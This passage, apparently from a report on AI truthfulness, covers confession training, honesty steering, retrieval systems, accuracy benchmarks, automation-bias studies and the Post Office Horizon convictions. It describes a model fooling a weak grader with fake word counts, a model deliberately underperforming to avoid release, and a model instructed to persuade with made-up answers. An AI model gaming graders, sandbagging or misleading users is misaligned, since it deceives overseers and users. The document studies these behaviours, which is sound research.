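Another approach is to train a model to produce a second output that describes what was wrong with the first. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. After answering, the model lists what a good answer should have done, reports whether its own answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A grader scores this "confession" only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

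The confession grader can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by a trick, so it earns more reward by using the trick. Even if denying the trick would fool the confession grader half the time, the model does better by admitting it, as long as the grader confirms more than half of such admissions. The grader usually should, because checking a specific admission is much easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

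They tested this with a deliberately weak grader. The tasks asked for sentences of set lengths, such as one of 12 words followed by one of 18. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. As training continued, the grader caught fewer of these failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

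A later comparison covered several other kinds of bad behaviour. After training, the model was generally more likely to state that the behaviour had made its answer fail. One test seemed to show the opposite. It gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, because a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give that reason.

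Confessions work less well when a fault comes from confusion. A model that guessed a birthday might report that it had guessed, but a model that repeated an outdated figure can't report the error if it had no sign that the figure was outdated. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about the faults people ask about and leave out others. So the method gives some assurance that a model reports its own conduct honestly, but the report helps a user only if the system shows it or acts on it.

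### Steering a model through its internal states

Researchers can also try to make a model more honest without retraining it, by changing the activations it computes as it processes text. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* describes a method that uses pairs of prompts, one designed to produce an honest answer and the other a dishonest one. Software subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's in each pair, and finds the main direction these differences share. It then pushes the model's activations in that direction while the model answers a new question.

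A model processes text in a series of layers, and earlier researchers had often pushed at only one of them. The new method spreads the push over many layers, with a strength at layer ℓ of:

Strength = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the layer with the strongest push and σ sets how widely the push spreads. If μ is 16 and σ is 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get about 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get about 14%.

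The researchers tested seven small open models on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Spreading the push across layers raised Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score from 20.8 to 38.0 out of 100. Pushing at a single layer had less predictable effects. It lowered one Qwen model's score from 23.4 to 20.9, whereas the spread-out push raised it to 30.1. But a Mistral model scored higher with the single-layer push, at 40.7 compared with 32.9. The researchers chose their settings on a quarter of the benchmark and reported results for all of it, so the gains may look slightly larger than they would on new cases.

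These scores are low even after steering. A higher score means only that the model's statements match its beliefs more often, and those beliefs may be false. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on the closed models behind most popular chatbots, though the makers could.

### One question through a combined system

Kusuma and colleagues built a system that combines retrieval, a checking step and abstention. A retriever finds the documents most similar to the question. A classifier then checks whether each document contains enough information to answer it. If none does, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, the model answers using the first document that passed. The system searches Pythia's training data, but a developer could use the same design to search the web.

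According to the broadcasters' toolkit, Microsoft's Copilot said around June 2025 that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. Copilot accurately cited a 2023 story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but the story was out of date. The table traces what would happen if a system like Kusuma and colleagues' were asked in June 2025 how many members NATO had and relied on the same story.

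| Step | What happens | How a falsehood can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search finds the 2023 story | The source is outdated or mistaken |
| Check | The classifier finds that the story gives the number of members | A document can be relevant and wrong |
| Abstention | The system doesn't abstain, because a document passed the check | The system abstains only when it finds nothing relevant |
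| Answer | The model says "30" and cites the story | The model can also misread a correct document |

Every step works as designed, and the answer is false.

A better check would do little about this. Suppose that for 1,000 questions the search finds a correct document 900 times, an outdated one 40 times, and nothing relevant 60 times. The classifier rejects 90% of the irrelevant documents and mistakenly rejects 5% of those that contain an answer, whether correct or outdated. The system then gives 899 answers, of which 44 are false, or 4.9%. It abstains on 101 questions, including 45 for which it had found a correct document. If the classifier never made a mistake, the system would give 940 answers, of which 40 would be false, or 4.3%. A perfect check mainly gives users more answers, because most of the false answers come from outdated documents, which the check isn't designed to detect.

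The developer could tell the system to prefer the newest document, which would have helped with NATO. But in a developing story, the newest report may be the least certain. Comparing several documents would help too, unless they all copied the same mistake.

### How accurate current systems are

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

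Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and abstain or answer only partly on the other 9%. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. The top score in its ranking later rose to 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and to 44 with GPT-6 Astra. The questions did not get easier, since the current version, from October 2026, leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

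The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's responses that are wrong among those that aren't right. Fable 5.2's rate is more than half (12 out of 21), so when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of only 4%. Its net score was no higher than 64, so it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right, but it got fewer than one in twenty wrong. If the benchmark deducted three points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would drop from 67 to about 43, while Carbon would lose at most nine points. Someone might reasonably prefer Fable if they can check the answers, but Carbon if they can't.

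A low hallucination rate alone means little, because a model can achieve one by hardly ever answering. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis.

These tests measure recall, but many chatbots now search before they answer. The largest study of how such products handle news is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

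That figure covers much more than false statements, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Problems with sources affected 31% of the answers, and problems with accuracy affected 20%. Gemini raised the average, since 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the others. All four had accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

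Some of the false answers were about basic facts. When broadcasters asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one of them the name of Francis, who had died in April. One of these answers, from Copilot, also included the date of his death.

The products were already improving. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of the 362 answers it tested in December 2024, and in 37% of the 237 it tested in the later round. These samples are small, but the comparison may understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the products in the first round and free versions in the second.

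The chatbots also refused to answer less often. In the full study they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found a larger change. Chatbots gave no answer to 31% of its questions in August 2024, but answered all of them in August 2025, once they could search the web.

The EBU was still citing its 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure was out of date by then, because the study had tested products based on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which developers have since replaced several times.

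Newer tests are smaller, and their results are mixed. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But some presented outdated policies as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some chatbots also changed their answers from day to day, which someone who asked only once would not notice.

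The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found that their answers varied widely in quality, with a "long tail" of poor ones. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports this finding alongside the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which said that leading models still gave confident wrong answers "at significant rates". The best scores on AA-Omniscience have risen a good deal since then.

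The most encouraging recent test compared chatbots with the search engines they are replacing. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. A chatbot can be wrong fairly often and still leave people better informed than a page of links would.

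### Two views of what the methods achieve

On the optimistic view, these results show that engineers can supply truthfulness by degrees. Engineers have raised models' truth rates and can make models abstain more often, and no single method has to be perfect if each removes some of the errors that the others miss. Even people who take care to be accurate make mistakes, so it would be odd to demand a guarantee from a machine.

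Sceptics reply that no method deals with truth itself. Retrieval makes an answer depend on its source, a proof checker on the formal statement, and training on the grader. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that AI systems are "plausibility engines", not "truth engines". He argues that telling a model to optimise for anything other than truth will erode the truth. Training for customer satisfaction did have that effect in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. But developers cannot optimise for truth directly. They can only reward an answer for matching a source, passing a program's check or being judged true by a person, so truthfulness depends more on the quality of that check than on the developers' aim.

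The check works better for some kinds of claims than for others. It is nearly perfect for arithmetic and formal mathematics, and the optimists are right about those. An answer can still be false if the problem was set up wrong, but people can often find that mistake by reading a line or two.

For recorded facts, such as birthdays, opening hours or the number of NATO members, the optimistic view is right to a degree. The degree depends on how well people do the ordinary work of keeping the record correct and current and making sure the system finds it. The broadcasters' results suggest that this work helps. Excluding sourcing problems, only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem.

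The sceptical view fits contested questions much better. When the broadcasters asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, 40% of the answers had a significant problem of this kind. Retrieval can help with part of such a question, because a citation can settle a claim like "The European Parliament says that...". But someone still has to decide whose views to include and how much space to give them. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy through poor context and judgement. A grader could reward better judgement, but people who disagree about Orbán will also disagree about which answers are better.

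New questions are also difficult because a reliable source may not exist yet. The broadcasters found significant problems, again apart from sourcing, in 47% of the answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. The official count had kept rising, and articles from different days gave different totals. An answer such as "at least 3,000 by 3 April, and the count is still rising" would have been more accurate than a single figure, but a chatbot has to recognize that the count was still changing when its source was written. Training can reward this caution. In 2025, though, chatbots were becoming more willing to answer, and the BBC's reviewers complained that they filled gaps with explanation when a good journalist would have said, "We don't know."

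## How far people defer to automated tools

A chatbot's false answer does harm mainly when somebody believes it or acts on it, so the damage depends partly on whether users check the tool's answers, ignore them or follow them despite contrary evidence.

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists used simulated cockpits to study how far people defer to automated tools. Their results can look contradictory, because people followed machines that were plainly wrong in some experiments and abandoned machines that outperformed them in others.

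### Bias, complacency and well-placed trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated tool's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a sign saying the road is closed. Complacency means no longer checking the tool's output. A driver who has stopped reading road signs is complacent even when the satnav is right. Complacency often leads to automation bias, but a driver can also read the sign and believe the satnav anyway.

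It can be reasonable to follow a tool that turns out to be wrong, because even a tool that deserves deference is sometimes wrong. People trust a tool the right amount if they rely on it about as much as is warranted by how often it is right on that kind of question. To show bias, researchers need cases in which people had better evidence and didn't use it.

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes pilots who received a false engine fire warning in a simulator. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they could have consulted five other signs of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

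### Following a faulty aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on simulated flight tasks. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button at each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

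The aid missed six events and gave false prompts on six other occasions. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, whereas students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the false prompts, though they could have seen that the prompts were false by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of the false prompts, and almost a quarter followed all six.

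People with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other group. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was correct and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would cause more errors than it prevented once it failed on more than about one event in five, though people would probably watch such an unreliable aid more closely.

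On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more false prompts tended to make fewer errors. (According to one passage in Skitka's text, the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the report's correlations show the opposite.) Distrust may have made these students more careful, or careful students may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

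A robot experiment at Georgia Tech, reported in the university's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and had a robot lead each of them to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the marked doorway they had entered through.

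*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. But the robot was pointing to a real exit, and although its earlier mistakes were a reason to doubt it in general, they weren't evidence that this exit was the wrong one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that the participants may have sensed no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The follow-up trials are better evidence of automation bias, because some people still followed the robot's directions in trials where it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

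### Abandoning a better algorithm

People can also trust a tool too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In one, 361 participants predicted business students' percentile ranks among their classmates. Some first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some saw their own, some both and some neither. They then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine their bonus of $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

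People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who compared the model with a human saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Participants in the business-student study would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 using the model's predictions and $1.38 using their own.

The model was not very good. Its predictions were off by about 22 percentiles on average and came within 5 percentiles less than one time in five. Participants had reason to be unimpressed, but their own predictions were off by about 27 percentiles. They reacted in much the same way to a second forecasting task, in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. By contrast, seeing a human's mistakes did not clearly make them less likely to choose the human.

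By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below his real weight) and let them guess again. Participants who were told that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, and those who were told it came from people moved 30%. Someone who had first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

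Logg and colleagues also used Dietvorst's second forecasting task, but didn't show anyone the model's past results. In this version, 88% of participants preferred the model's forecasts to another participant's, and 66% preferred them to their own.

### Why the results differ

Visible errors probably explain most of the difference. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or had no clear preference before they saw any results. In the flight experiment, students could discover the aid's errors only by looking at the gauges, which many didn't do, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues displayed every error on the screen.

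Deference also depends on the task. Robinette's volunteers followed a robot that had already made mistakes, but in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot after it had made mistakes. Time pressure may explain the difference. Logg and colleagues also cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, which is reasonable because there is no correct answer that a computer could be better at finding.

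The effect of expertise is less clear. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals. They discounted advice from both people and algorithms, which made their forecasts less accurate. Yet the pilots in the simulator were also experts, and they acted on a false alarm. Perhaps experts resist advice mostly when they have already formed an opinion, which the pilots had no time to do.

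*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI system's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Only 27 people took part, and confidence is not the same as knowledge, but the result helps explain why someone might defer to a chatbot about tax law and argue with it about football.

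### Whether users of language models can tell right from wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how visible errors affect people using language models. Participants answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the model which answers to defend, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants across the experiments adopted the model's answer.

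| | Model with a record of right answers | Model with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Participants who got feedback learned to rely on the good model and resist the bad one, but without feedback the model's record made no clear difference. Even feedback did little to protect people who were unsure of their own answer. The first experiment ended with a question the participant had felt unsure about, and 61% accepted the answer of a model that had just been wrong four times in a row.

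In that experiment, participants accepted 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They accepted true answers more often than false ones only when they had been very confident beforehand. Participants who received feedback noticed that the bad model was often wrong, but they could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them. In a later experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

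Ordinary chatbots should be less dangerous than the one Jones and colleagues tested. They told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to make things up, and chose questions that people tend to get wrong. Their results show how poorly people detect false answers on subjects they don't know, but don't measure how often chatbots mislead people.

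A wrong answer from AI can also stop people from saying they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure details of films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

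Newer models often answered most of these film questions correctly, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people had rightly judged that they didn't know the answer and then gave up that judgement. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it often does above search results.

### Wording, citations and warnings

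Explanations can increase people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviews studies of people using chatbots and similar tools. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra words did not make the answers more accurate.

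A tool's stated confidence affects how people respond to it, though not always as designers expect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when an AI system was highly certain (about 5.9 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search and coloured some passages to indicate how certain the system was. The colouring lowered trust, even when it marked high certainty in green as well as low certainty in orange.

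Li and Aral found that broken or invented source links raised trust about as much as real ones, but Blanchard and colleagues report that sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers. Both findings make sense if links help readers who open them and only reassure the many who don't.

In real conversations, chatbots often give users no link to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Among answers containing a claim that users could check, about 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written-out web address. The saved records may have lost some links. Users questioned or disputed 29% of these answers in their next message. This is a fair amount of scrutiny, but much of it may have been users asking the same chatbot whether it was sure. The records do not show which users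 looked something up elsewhere.

Warnings tend to change people's stated trust in AI more than their use of it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no detectable effect on whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested fuller warnings about specific risks with 500 people seeking health information. Trust was almost half a standard deviation lower than with a standard disclaimer, and it fell most among those who knew least about AI, who had trusted it most. But participants did not become more confident about when to rely on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), showing the evidence for each claim in an answer also lowered trust without detectably changing reliance, although with only 26 participants, a modest change could easily have gone undetected.

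A useful warning has to make people doubt a tool's wrong answers more than its right ones, because lowering trust equally in every answer is not an improvement. Suppose a tool gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and its user accepts 90% of each. If a warning reduces this to 70% of each, the user rejects two more wrong answers but also 18 more right ones.

### Checking less as tools improve

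As tools become more accurate, people have less reason to check them. Axios reports the worry that people may stop checking altogether, partly because checking can take up the time a tool saves. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while its users go from checking 80% of its outputs to checking 10%. If they choose outputs at random and catch every error in those they check, the average number of errors they miss per 1,000 outputs falls only from 20 to 18.

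| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 20 |
| Outputs checked | 800 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 2 |
| Errors left uncaught | 20 (2%) | 18 (1.8%) |

The better tool makes 80% fewer errors, but only 10% fewer get past its users. If they had kept checking 80% of the outputs, only four errors would have got through.

The users may be right to check less. They save 700 checks, and each check is now less likely to find an error. If a check takes two minutes, finding one error used to take 20 minutes on average and now takes 100. That may be too long for restaurant tips, but not for court filings, where lawyers have submitted invented cases. Complacency is a problem when people check less without considering how much harm an error could do.

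Users can also get better at choosing which outputs to check. If half of the 20 remaining errors are in a recognisable group of 100 outputs, such as answers about rarely prescribed drugs, checking only that group would leave 10 errors uncaught instead of 18.

An employer usually can't count the errors that people miss, but could measure how often they miss them by using a method from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). The researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and checked whether those errors influenced the work participants handed in.

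### Which remedies work

Telling people to check is not very effective. In a second flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues gave 144 students different instructions about a similar aid. Students told only that they could verify its prompts followed an average of 3.84 of six false ones, while those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not clearly fewer. Training students about automation bias and how to avoid it did help, but they still followed 2.59, more than two in five. Displaying the word "Verify" with every prompt made no difference, nor did adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no prompt.

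Giving people a financial stake in answering correctly helps somewhat. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, participants consulted the AI less, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. That was still less than the 28% that people managed with neither AI nor payment.

Responsibility may work in a similar way, but it is hard to impose. *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful people. According to Axios, a 2026 paper found that service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

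Prompt feedback had the largest effect in these experiments, but people often ask chatbots questions whose answers they won't learn for months, if ever. An employer could instead let staff practise on past cases with known answers. Feedback can also make people rely on a tool too little. Seeing results led Dietvorst's participants to abandon the better forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) offers a simple remedy. People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts slightly.

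Descriptions of where a tool tends to fail look more promising than general warnings, because people can use them to judge which answers to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. The evidence is still limited, and someone has to find out where a tool fails before those failures can be described.

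Designers can also make people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. Biswas and Lin, reviewing earlier experiments, note that such measures can reduce overreliance. But they take effort, and many people use the tool to save effort.

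## How courts and public bodies treat computer output

Someone who relies on a chatbot for a restaurant's opening hours suffers the consequences of any mistake, but when a court relies on computer output, a mistake may send someone else to prison. Judges can't check every output, so they use rules about who has to show that a computer was right or wrong. Some of these rules treat output like an instrument's reading, which people may rely on unless something suggests a fault. Others treat it more like a witness's statement, which the other side can test before the court relies on it.

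### The presumption in England and Wales

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence to show that it met two conditions, which the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes. First, there had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking a statement was inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. Second, the computer had to have been working properly at the relevant times, or any fault had to be one that did not affect the document or the accuracy of its contents.

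In practice this was not very demanding, because prosecutors could rely on a signed certificate. In a 1993 shoplifting case, *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective familiar with the tills could vouch for them and that no computer expert was needed. In 1997 it accepted a reading from a breath-test machine whose clock was wrong, because the clock did not affect the measurement of alcohol. Both decisions were sensible, but a store detective knows only that a till usually works, and can't tell whether its program makes rare errors.

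The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It argued that the section did not address incorrect input, which it considered a major cause of inaccuracy, and that complying was getting harder as computers became more complex. Someone who received a printout from another company, for example, might know nothing about the computer that produced it. The commission also drew on the view that most computer errors are either easy to notice or come from the data people enter. A scale that always reads 20 grams too heavy is an exception, because its error is hard to notice and does not come from the data entered.

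Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly at the time in question. They had long presumed the same of devices such as traffic lights. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the party relying on its output then has to prove that it was.

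This is a reasonable way to save time with traffic lights. Other drivers notice when the lights fail, and a council keeps repair records, so a driver with a genuine complaint can look for evidence. Someone accused on the basis of a large accounting system's output may be unable to get evidence of the system's faults, because the company that runs it holds that evidence.

### The Horizon convictions

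The state-owned British Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. The technology company Fujitsu ran the system. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most of the branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money.

Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. Suppose a branch began with £10,000, took in £4,000 and paid out £6,000. Horizon would show that it should have £8,000, and the subpostmaster would count the cash to check. If there was only £5,000 in the safe, the branch had a shortfall of £3,000. Someone might have stolen the money or made a mistake, or Horizon might have recorded a transaction wrongly.

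One such error occurred at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen seemed to freeze, so she kept pressing Enter. Each press recorded another £8,000. After four presses, the system showed £32,000, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000 that looked the same as a theft on paper, although no money was missing.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed accounts that showed cash they didn't have. They had often signed to keep their branches open while they tried to find the error.

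Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, pleaded not guilty to stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault, and hired a computer expert. But the expert could only suggest what might have gone wrong, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled most of the records needed to find out. A jury convicted her in October 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

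Shortly before Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had made the accounts of about 60 branches wrong. A note of the discussion included a warning that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but nobody told Misra's lawyers. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, so it hadn't caused her shortfall. Knowing about it would still have helped her lawyers challenge the prosecution's claim that the system was robust.

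A high overall truth rate would not have justified these convictions either. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, for a total of 120,000 balances a year. If Horizon produces a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000, and theft produces a real one equally often, there will be 12 false shortfalls and 12 real ones that year. Horizon's figures are right 99.99% of the time, but prosecutors look only at accounts with a shortfall, so the truth rate that matters to a jury is 50%.

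In 2019, 555 claimants led by a former subpostmaster, Alan Bates, won a civil case against the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times. He concluded that the original version, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts from outside the branch without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

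The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It criticised the Horizon software, but its main reason was the Post Office's conduct. The Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon and had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them. It had also treated shortfalls recorded by an unreliable system as definite losses and left defendants to disprove them. Officials running Robodebt similarly treated calculated debts as real and left benefit recipients to disprove them.

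Appeals were slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, apart from a few that the Court of Appeal had already considered. Scotland passed its own Act soon afterwards. Both Acts quashed convictions as a class, without anyone deciding what had caused each shortfall. After so many years, it was often impossible to tell which of Horizon's figures were correct. Ministers accepted that this approach would probably clear some people who had stolen.

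The faults in the software and the failure to disclose them need different remedies. Better testing might have prevented the repeated £8,000 entry, but it would not have made the Post Office tell Misra's lawyers about the bug it knew of. If the Post Office had disclosed its records promptly, defendants could have rebutted the presumption, and the bugs would have caused expensive disputes rather than hundreds of wrongful convictions.

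Keeping section 69 might not have helped. In the 2019 case, nearly two decades after Parliament repealed the section, a Fujitsu employee still used its wording almost exactly in a witness statement, asserting that the system had been operating properly at all material times. A company that trusts its software, or wants others to trust it, can sign such a statement without investigating. The Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters in the 1990s over figures from an earlier program, Capture, while section 69 was in force. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026), an influential group told the Post Office in June 2026 that there was a "clear case" that those convictions were unsafe.

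### Attempts at reform

In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Peter Ladkin, a critic of Fetzer's argument about program verification, proposed a two-stage procedure. Anyone relying on a computer's output would first disclose the system's known bugs, error reports and audits, and describe how its developers managed changes to the software. If these raised no real doubt, the court could accept the output without further proof. Otherwise, the party relying on the output would have to prove it reliable. The procedure directly addresses Horizon's disclosure problem and doesn't require an expert in every case, but it still depends on the company keeping honest records of its own errors.

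The government ran a call for evidence from January to 15 April 2025, asking whether the presumption was still suitable and how hard it was to rebut. In the foreword, the justice minister Sarah Sackman described the presumption as meaning that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

The UK Government suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates. This would include evidence from accounting systems like Horizon and from programs that detect fraud or plagiarism, as well as automatic reports based on records that hospital staff enter on handheld devices. It would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, emails, photographs and video. The government worried that a revived section 69 might now apply to every text message in a rape or fraud case.

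The distinction works well for text messages, where the main question is usually what a person wrote. It works less well for breathalyser readouts and reports on the contents of mobile phones, which the government also wanted to exclude. A breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal, and software has to decode a phone's data before anyone can read it, so both can contain software errors. A better reason for excluding breathalysers is that engineers can check one against a sample of known strength, whereas nobody had an independent record of what each Post Office branch should have held.

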